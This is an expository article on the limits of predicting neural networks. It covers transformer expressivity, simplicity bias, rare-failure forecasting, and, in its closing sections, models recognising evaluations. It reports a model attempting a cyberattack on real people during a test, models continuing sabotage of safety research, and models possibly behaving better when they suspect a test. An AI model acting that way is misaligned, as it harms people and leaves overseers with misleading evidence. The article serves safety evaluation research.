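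The guarantee requires too much training data to be practical. In the proof, the rate of improvement depends on the square of the probability of the least likely sequence. If all binary sequences of 256 symbols are possible, the least likely has a probability of at most 2^−256, so the bound is uninformative below about 2^512 training sequences. Real networks learn from far fewer because they can generalise from one sequence to another, which the proof does not account for. The proof also assumes that training and test sequences have the same length, so it does not apply to the transformers' failure at 1,024 symbols.

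### Judging a model by its average score

A benchmark that averages over many tasks can't detect the errors in Li and Teng's construction. The 2024 experiment tested its networks on 6,000 sequences at a time. A source with a weight of 2^−20 produces about one sequence in a million, so a test of that size would miss it 99.4 per cent of the time. Even if the source appeared, averaging would make its effect on the loss small. A low average loss, though good evidence about the next task drawn from the same distribution, is therefore poor evidence about any particular rare task.

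Separate scores for different kinds of task are more informative than a single overall score. Li and Teng suggest that developers who know which category each training sequence belongs to should train the model to do well on its worst category. The model does not need the category labels after training. This method protects whole categories, but a rare source within a large category can still go unnoticed.

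They also consider raising the log loss of a whole sequence to a power p, which penalizes very bad predictions more heavily. This replaces the term η/w in the error with its pth root, where η now measures how far the model is from the best possible value of the new loss. For p = 2, a value of 10,500 would become about 100. The best model under this loss is no longer exactly the Bayesian mixture, and the difference adds a small term to the error that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

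Average scores are even less reliable for an agent, because its own choices affect which situations it meets. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the theorems to a model that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. Let κ be the largest factor by which any situation is more common when the agent is in use than in training. The error in a single environment can be of the order of κ × η × 2^K. If the agent regularly takes an action that occurred once in a hundred training runs, κ is about 100, and an error of 10,500 can become about a million over a long enough run.

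The two factors do not always multiply. If the agent's observations before a prediction do not distinguish the rare environment from the common ones, training has covered that situation as well as any other, and only κ matters. But an agent that plans with its model will tend to choose actions that the model predicts will have unusually good results. Suwandi points out that these may be the actions that were rare in training, where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

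## Which sequences recurrent networks and transformers can learn to continue

The transformers in the 2024 program-output experiment predicted well up to their training length of 256 symbols, but much worse soon after that. A correct rule works at any length, so a network that fails on longer sequences has not fully learned it. There may be no setting of the network's weights that follows the rule, or training may fail to find one, or training may find weights that follow the rule only at familiar lengths. To tell these explanations apart, researchers use formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, because mathematicians know how much memory each kind of rule requires.

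### The Chomsky hierarchy

In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted formal languages into classes according to the grammars that generate them. Each class also corresponds to a type of machine, and each machine in this table can do everything that the ones above it can:

| Class | Machine | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | A fixed number of states | Some 0s followed by some 1s |
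| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | Also an unlimited stack, with only the top entry readable | Palindromes, such as 0110 |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | Also a tape limited by the length of the input | Any string written twice, such as 011011 |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | Also an unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that halt |

A finite automaton cannot recognise palindromes because it would have to store the whole first half of the string, and long strings have more possible first halves than it has states. For a similar reason, it cannot keep predicting Turing's growing blocks of 1s. A pushdown automaton can put the first half of a palindrome on its stack, then take the symbols off one at a time and compare them with the second half. Nothing marks the middle, so it has to guess when to switch, which makes it *non-deterministic*. A stack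 returns symbols in reverse order, so this method fails for a string written twice.

### The 2022 experiment

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether these classes predict what networks can learn. In each of 15 tasks, a network read one string and had to produce another, such as the same string reversed. The researchers classified each task by the machine needed to do it. They trained 20,910 networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500.

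Half of the tasks appear below, with the percentage of output symbols each type of network got right. Guessing would score 20 per cent on the arithmetic and sorting tasks and 50 per cent on the others.

| Task | Class | Plain recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
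| Modular arithmetic with brackets | Context-free | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 |
| Duplicate a string | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Add binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Multiply binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Sort symbols | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

These scores are for the best of ten random starting points, because the aim was to test whether a type of network could learn the task at all. Delétang and colleagues counted a score of 90 per cent or more as success.

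Recurrent networks mostly behaved as the hierarchy predicts. Plain ones solved all four regular tasks and no others. Adding a stack let them solve three context-free tasks as well, and adding a tape let them solve four context-sensitive ones. LSTMs could also sort, which requires only counting. The networks often worked internally like the textbook machines. On the arithmetic task, for example, a network with a stack stored its current result when a bracket opened and retrieved it when the bracket closed.

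Transformers did not fit the pattern, because they could sort, and they could check whether a string's first and last symbols matched, but they failed at parity, which an automaton with two states can compute. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the positional encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position, because in longer strings these take values that did not occur in training. More training data did not help, which they suggested might mean hard limits on what larger models and more data can achieve. They also warned that their failure to find suitable weights did not prove that none existed.

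### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Suitable weights exist for parity. A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so it resembles a shallow electronic circuit more than a machine that reads one symbol at a time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the consequences. The most important class of problems is TC⁰, those that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. The number of gates may grow polynomially, and the circuits can use majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1, as well as the usual logic gates.

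If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows as the logarithm of the input length, every language it recognises in one pass is in TC⁰. Parity is in TC⁰ because a circuit can check, for every k at once, whether the input has at least k ones, and then whether the largest such k is odd. With fixed precision, transformers recognise only languages in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates and cannot compute parity. But 9 bits are enough to number 500 positions, so precision does not explain the failures in the 2022 experiment.

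Other regular tasks are probably impossible in one pass. One example is finding the final order of five objects after a long list of rearrangements. A finite automaton can do this with only 120 states, one for each order, by updating its state after each rearrangement. Complexity theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can do it for lists of every length, but nobody has proved this. They have not even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

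Adding layers would help more than widening them. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), transformers whose depth grows as the logarithm of the input length can probably solve problems outside TC⁰. To solve the same problems at a fixed depth, a transformer's width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

### Written reasoning as extra computation

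A language model can also gain steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, which researchers call *chain of thought*. For an input of n tokens, what a transformer can compute depends on how many tokens it may write first:

| Written steps | What the transformer can recognise |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only languages in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | All regular languages, but nothing beyond context-sensitive ones |
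| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the languages that a program can decide in polynomial time |
| No limit | Everything that a Turing machine can recognise |

The second row comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the results in the other rows. The results assume logarithmic precision but differ in how they idealise attention.

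In the proofs, the transformer simulates a Turing machine by writing a record of every step. To find the symbol under the machine's head, it adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote there. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) illustrates the need for such records with an experiment on rearranging five objects, in which transformers that wrote no intermediate results mostly scored about 20 per cent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

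Claims that a network is "Turing complete" depend on letting some resource grow without limit. A recurrent network whose state is 1,000 16-bit numbers has at most 2^16,000 states, so it is a finite automaton. Older proofs avoid this by allowing numbers with unlimited digits, so that one number can store a Turing machine's whole tape. Chain-of-thought proofs store the tape in the text instead. This needs much less precision, since 20 bits are enough to number a million tokens, but the text must be able to grow without limit.

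External memory and code execution provide the same resources more directly. The networks with stacks and tapes gained exactly the memory their tasks required. A model that can run code needs only a few tokens to write a program that counts the 1s in a string and divides by two, and the program works even on a string of a million symbols. The model only has to state the rule correctly, because the program carries it out.

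The language models of 2025 still had difficulty carrying out rules in text. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave twelve of them 115 tasks. One task lists a machine's instructions and asks how many steps it takes on the input "abba", which state it stops in, and how many marks of two kinds it leaves. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 27.8 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 20.0 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

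Dong and colleagues report that accuracy fell steadily as tasks moved up the hierarchy, but their figures show an uneven decline. o3 scored 33.3 per cent on regular tasks, 20.7 on deterministic context-free ones, 28.6 on non-deterministic context-free ones, 25.0 on context-sensitive ones and 21.7 on recursively enumerable ones. GPT-5 scored lowest on deterministic context-free tasks, at 6.9 per cent. The hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory they need, which is apparently not the main difficulty for a model simulating a small machine in writing. More samples and longer reasoning kept improving the results, so Dong and colleagues attribute the failures to inefficiency rather than an absolute limit. Ordinary programs solved the tasks in under a thousandth of a second, while o3's average time ranged from 21 to 77 seconds across the classes.

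### Which rules carry over to longer inputs

A better predictor of success on longer inputs is whether the rule can be written in C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier symbols and compare the counts. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate up to 500 on regular languages that C-RASP can express, and got steadily worse on the others. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) offers an explanation. For rules outside a slightly extended version of C-RASP, a transformer needs larger weights or more of them as inputs get longer. If training favours simpler solutions, the transformer will tend to learn one that works only for the lengths in the training data.

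Writing out reasoning steps does not automatically solve this problem. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that every language with a chain of thought expressible in extended C-RASP is in TC⁰. Transformers with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings can represent much more than this by writing out their steps. But under an idealised model of training, what they learn from short examples is guaranteed to carry over to much longer ones only if the problem is in TC⁰.

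The two main obstacles are copying arbitrary text and finding the latest entry about something in a long record. Kraus and colleagues avoid the first by giving each position its own label, called a signpost, so that the model can match labels instead of working out positions. They avoid the second by recording changes. Suppose a memory cell starts at 0 and the record lists every change to its value. The cell contains 1 exactly when there have been more changes from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0, so the model only has to compare two counts. They prove that, with an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length.

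The format also matters in practice. Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers to compute parity by writing "even, odd, even, odd" until they had written one more word than there were 1s in the input. For 1101 they write four words, and the last one, "odd", is the answer. Models trained this way on inputs of up to 30 symbols still worked on inputs of 60, but models trained with an ordinary chain of thought did not. For rearranging five objects, models using signposts alone succeeded at up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved this further.

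The same ideas helped three pretrained language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked for the final values of variables in a piece of code, all three did much better if a comment after each assignment gave the old and new values. But Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that a "change" is easier to define for a memory cell than for an ordinary problem.

### A preference for simple functions

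Separate evidence supports the idea that training favours simple solutions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied networks that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2^128 possible functions. They set the weights at random 100 million times, recorded which function each network computed, and measured its complexity by how well its list of 128 outputs compressed. The probability of getting a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity increased.

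They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better when the target function was simple. Starting with larger random weights weakened their bias towards simple functions, and they made more errors on simple targets. All the networks did badly on very complex targets.

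A strong preference for simple functions is necessary because complex functions are so numerous. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^−K, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability falls more slowly, complex functions get most of the total probability. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), concludes that the networks' bias exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions.

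Language models show a similar preference for simple sequences. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, found that GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probabilities to number sequences with short descriptions, and that this preference was stronger in larger versions. Even language models with random weights favoured simple sequences. However, *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work in which transformers failed to learn from certain noisy datasets because of their extreme bias towards simplicity.

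### Whether simplicity answers the no-free-lunch theorems

According to the *no-free-lunch theorems*, all learning methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any method of guessing makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history. If all the histories are equally probable, every method is wrong half the time on average.

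Goldblum and colleagues argue that this limit does not hold for real data, because real data shares structure. The theorems average over datasets that are almost all incompressible, while real datasets compress well, and neural networks are biased towards the same kind of structure. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter had already used Kolmogorov complexity to argue for one universal bias that would work in every interesting domain.

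Sterkenburg and Grünwald also reject the equal weighting, which they say amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. But they maintain that any method that uses only data must have some bias, so none is universal. One can justify a method only relative to a chosen model, by showing that it does as well as that model allows. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) adds that a bias towards simplicity probably makes predictions worse on more random data.

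These positions are closer than they sound. Goldblum and colleagues give a good explanation of why the same networks succeed on so many problems, but it relies on past data having been simple, so it cannot show that future data must be. "Simple" also has to mean simple for the network. Parity, for example, has a very short program, yet transformers trained in the ordinary way do not learn it in a form that works on strings longer than those in training.

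### A good solution that training does not find

One could try to make the network's notion of simplicity match that of programs. A *two-part code* describes a model h and then whatever the model fails to predict. As in the definition of epiplexity, its total length in bits is the length of the model's description plus the log loss:

−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h),

where α(h) is the probability that the code gives the model in advance and p(Y | X, h) is the probability that the model gives to the correct outputs Y for the inputs X.

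In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues find that networks already behave somewhat like this. On a partly artificial benchmark, the networks relied on simple but unreliable cues when data were scarce and switched to more complex ones as data increased, in the same order as an optimal two-part code would.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are codes for transformers that can exploit any regularity a program can. The weights act as an interpreter for a universal Turing machine, and extra tokens at the start of the input hold the program, so describing the model takes only a fixed number of bits more than describing the program. As the number of layers and the input length grow, the best total code length approaches the shortest that any two-part code could achieve, up to a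 constant.

That code is impractical to train with, so Shaw and colleagues also built a smooth version, with the same guarantee, in which weights have short descriptions if they cluster around a few shared values. The researchers tested it on parity in work they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. For comparison, they also wrote a solution directly, using a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights.

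| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log loss only | – | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| From the compiler | Description length | 870 | 100% |

All three fitted the training data perfectly. The new objective scores the compiled solution much better, since its description is more than 3,000 times shorter, but training from random weights did not come close to it. In a smaller network with the same problem, the shared values had merged into a single broad cluster, which may be part of the cause. The theorem is only about the best possible solution and does not guarantee that an optimiser will reach it.

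### Representation, optimisation, data and running time

A trained network can therefore fall short of the ideal predictor for several reasons, which call for different remedies. If it cannot represent the rule, as is probably the case for rearranging five objects in one pass, more training won't help, and the network needs more layers, written steps or external memory. Optimisation can also fail to find good weights that exist, as with the compiled solution to parity. Fortnow's example of the encrypted messages shows that finding such weights can be as hard as breaking a cipher.

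Strings of up to 40 symbols, however many there are, also can't distinguish parity from a rule that agrees with it up to that length and differs afterwards. From the same strings, Solomonoff's predictor gives more weight to parity because parity has the shorter program, but the rule a transformer learns depends on its design and training. Longer examples or a better format for written reasoning may lead it to learn parity.

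Even a network that has learned the right rule needs enough steps to apply it. Multiplying binary numbers by the usual method takes a number of steps that grows with the square of their length, but the recurrent networks in the 2022 experiment took only a fixed number of steps per symbol. A model can take more steps by writing out its reasoning, but it can make an error at each one. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly.

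## Forecasting what deployed language models will do

Developers have to forecast how a language model will behave before they release it, using fallible methods that are often trained models themselves. This is difficult because the prompts the model will receive don't exist yet, and there will be far too many of them to test. Computability is seldom the obstacle, since a copy of the model run with the same prompt and random numbers will give the same response if the hardware rounds numbers the same way. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking whatever code an AI agent might write, but developers don't need one to estimate how often a model will fail on future prompts.

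### Predicting where a model will succeed

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a *base* system, which does a task, from an *alt* system, which predicts whether the result will be good. The alt system can be much simpler because it does not have to do the task, and it can make its forecast before the base system starts. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, and an alt system can pick out a half of the questions on which the model is right 95 per cent of the time. A company could use the model for that half and give people the other half, on which the model is right only 45 per cent of the time.

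Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built alt systems for 15 language models. They collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate each question on 18 scales. Most scales measure how much of an ability or branch of knowledge the question demands, such as logical reasoning or natural science. Others measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. The levels run from 0 to 5 and above, and as a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people should be able to manage each level as the one below. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters.

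A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. One of the models, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands levels of 2 and 1, and the model got 90.5 per cent of the questions right. OlymMATH Hard demands levels of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model got 13.3 per cent right.

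For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to give a probability for each question. Its inputs were the 18 levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two forecasters that used the text of the question: a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, and a random forest given a numerical summary of the words.

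The main score was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the forecaster gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model gets right than to one that it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The averages below, which give more weight to stronger models, come from the preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025):

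| Forecaster | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest using demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Random forest using a summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, a forecaster that took 4 seconds to train did as well as one that took 300 hours on a graphics processor, and was better calibrated. The faster forecaster's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. A forecaster that gave every question the model's average score would also be well calibrated on familiar tasks, but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

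Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the ADeLe method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The matching figure in the paper seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which measures something other than accuracy and applies to familiar tasks. GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success would be 71 per cent accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

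The decline on new benchmarks was steepest for models that reason in writing before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues say this is probably because their 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands uncovered and few questions were hard enough to make the best models fail. More questions could fix both problems. Because o1 was the strongest of the 15 models, the method will need much harder questions for the models of late 2026. So far it predicts only whether an answer will be correct, although researchers could add scales for safety.

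### What a model can predict about itself

Zhou and colleagues report that language models' estimates of their own uncertainty are no better than the forecasts of outside assessors, so a base model is not necessarily the best choice for its own alt system. Getting those estimates also requires running the model, and often access to its internal calculations. Computability theory does not prevent a model from learning its own error rates, but, like an outside assessor, it needs a record of where it has succeeded and failed. It may also lack the time to work through a long problem before saying whether it will solve it.

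A model's assessment of an action can also be a poor guide to whether it will take that action. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. This is only indirect evidence about self-prediction, because they asked about the consequences of attacking and not about what the model would do. Still, a tester relying on the model's answers would have expected far fewer attacks.

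Self-prediction has one limit that no amount of data can remove. A model that is asked "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" and may say only "yes" or "no" cannot answer correctly. If it says "yes", it has predicted a "no" that it did not give, and if it says "no", it has denied giving the answer that it gave. This is the diagonal argument again, and it applies to people too. An outside forecaster who keeps the prediction secret does not face this limit, because the model will say one word or the other. In practice, the problem could arise if a model sees a forecast of its behaviour before it acts, because it may then act differently.

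### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Some failures are so harmful that even one in a million uses would be too many. Suppose a developer runs a million independent tests, drawn from the same mix of prompts that users will send, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1,000,000p).

The chance of seeing no failures in a million tests is 5 per cent when the failure rate p is about 3 in a million, because e^−3 is about 0.05. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time, so 3 in a million is a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. At that bound, a billion uses could produce up to about 3,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure.

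This limit comes only from having too few samples. If each test yields only a pass or a fail, and the developer assumes nothing else about the model, more computing power cannot produce a better bound from a million passes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, whereas a typical evaluation contains hundreds or thousands.

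### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues get more out of each test by measuring a probability. A model that refuses a dangerous request might comply with the same request once in a thousand attempts. They call this the prompt's *elicitation probability*. One can estimate it by sampling many responses, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful response directly from the model's token probabilities. Their method has four steps:

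1. Find the elicitation probability p of every prompt in a small test.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, for example, the highest score is a one-in-1,000 event and the tenth highest is a one-in-100 event.
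4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

In the following invented example, −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the score rises by about 0.69 each time:

| Number of prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln p for the riskiest prompt | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Its elicitation probability | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 3,000 | 1.8% | 13.5% |

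A test of 1,000 prompts is enough to estimate the first two columns, and the other two come from the line. Even the riskiest prompt in the test would almost certainly have looked safe if the developer had sampled only one response to it.

Extreme value theory gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight far enough into the tail.

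To test the method, they had a language model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which mostly reflects ordinary prompts. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

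| Forecast | From the ten highest scores | From a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one specified harmful response, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, or 86 per cent when 900 prompts were used to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72 per cent of the forecasts were off by less than 1, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these large misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was less than 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.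 It therefore tended to overestimate the risk, which is the better bias for a safety test.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. The average forecast error was 0.17, and 75 per cent of forecasts were right about whether any prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the developer's instructions to the model. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when none of the tested instructions had made the model favour the bad option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

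Low elicitation probabilities can also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of getting at least one is 63 per cent.

These forecasts are useful, but they depend on the riskiest test prompts resembling the riskiest ones in use. If one prompt in ten million contains a phrase that always triggers the behaviour, the ten highest scores from 1,000 prompts will almost certainly not reflect it. We likewise learn little about a model's worst errors from a good average score. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against sets of prompts at most about a thousand times larger than the test set. They also drew the test set and the larger sets from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. More samples from the same source would help with the rare phrase, but they wouldn't supply the missing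 information about new kinds of prompt.

### An agent in a changed environment

Bellot and two colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated how much an observer can infer about such changes from behaviour alone. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the observer unlimited data from one environment and ask what an agent will do in another. They make three main assumptions:

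- The agent behaves as if it has a causal model of the world, which includes what would happen if someone intervened to change something.
- In the original environment, this model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every decision. They call such an agent *grounded*.
- The agent chooses whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to its model, and the observer's data include the utility of each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1.

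Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Two patients in five have a certain level of blood pressure. A works for half of these patients, and B works for all of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients.

Now suppose the AI has to treat people who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. The drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent who would have had that level anyway. For the other 60 per cent, no observation shows how either treatment would work once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The AI's model may imply that A would work for all of them or for none, and the same is true of B:

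| Treatment | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |

Under the AI's model, B could therefore be up to 0.4 worse than A or up to 0.8 better. The observer cannot rule out either choice, despite knowing exactly how the AI behaves in the original environment.

The observer could predict more if the new situation were more common in the data. Let q be the share of patients who already have the blood pressure in question. B's lowest utility is q, and A's highest is q/2 + (1 − q). Once q exceeds two-thirds, the AI must rate B higher, so the observer can predict that the AI will not choose A. Watching the agent in several environments can similarly narrow the range.

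Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, B could be worse by up to 0.55, rather than 0.4. The AI might instead have its own idea of health. If the observer knows only that the AI counts as healthy at least 90 per cent of the patients who do well, B could be worse by up to 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the measured one, the data place no limit on the AI's preferences in the new environment.

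Bellot and colleagues also prove that no data can let an observer rule out any decision when the change itself is unspecified, even for a grounded agent whose goal is known. Suppose the AI learns that blood pressure works differently in a new hospital, but not how. For any two decisions, some model that fits all the data makes the first worse than the second by the full 1 point of utility. The observer can infer more if it knows how common each blood pressure level is in the new hospital. In their example, where the share of patients with the level rises from 40 to 90 per cent, B could be worse than A by at most 0.55, though this is still not enough to rule it out.

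All these limits come from missing information, so they hold even for an observer with unlimited computing power and any number of observations from the original environment. But they apply only to guarantees based on behaviour. Someone with a copy of the agent could put it in a simulation of the new hospital and watch what it does. A forecaster could also give probabilities by assuming that some world models are more likely than others, perhaps because they are simpler, but could not tell from the original data whether that assumption is right.

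The theorem is harder to apply to language models because they may not maximise any fixed utility. But an agent that need not satisfy the theorem's assumptions may be harder to predict than one that must, since it could behave in even more ways that fit the same data.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may be able to tell tests from real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

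Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and never suspects one in ordinary use. If it suspects 96 per cent of the million clean tests, only the other 40,000 provide evidence about ordinary use. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 in 40,000, which allows 75,000 failures in a billion uses instead of 3,000. If the model suspected every test, there would be no bound, however many tests the developer ran.

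The 96 per cent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model that was equally suspicious in real use, or that ignored its suspicions, would behave the same way in both settings. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes *evaluation awareness*, recognising a test, from *evaluation invariance*, behaving the same either way. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test influenced a choice, and found them in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A developer needs to know both to correct a forecast.

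A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting how often models mention being tested is also not enough. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. Some models raised the possibility of a test unprompted more often than others, but even a model that seldom did so could tell tests from real use when asked.

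In later tests of this kind, UK AISI placed models in situations where sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advises caution about its results because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

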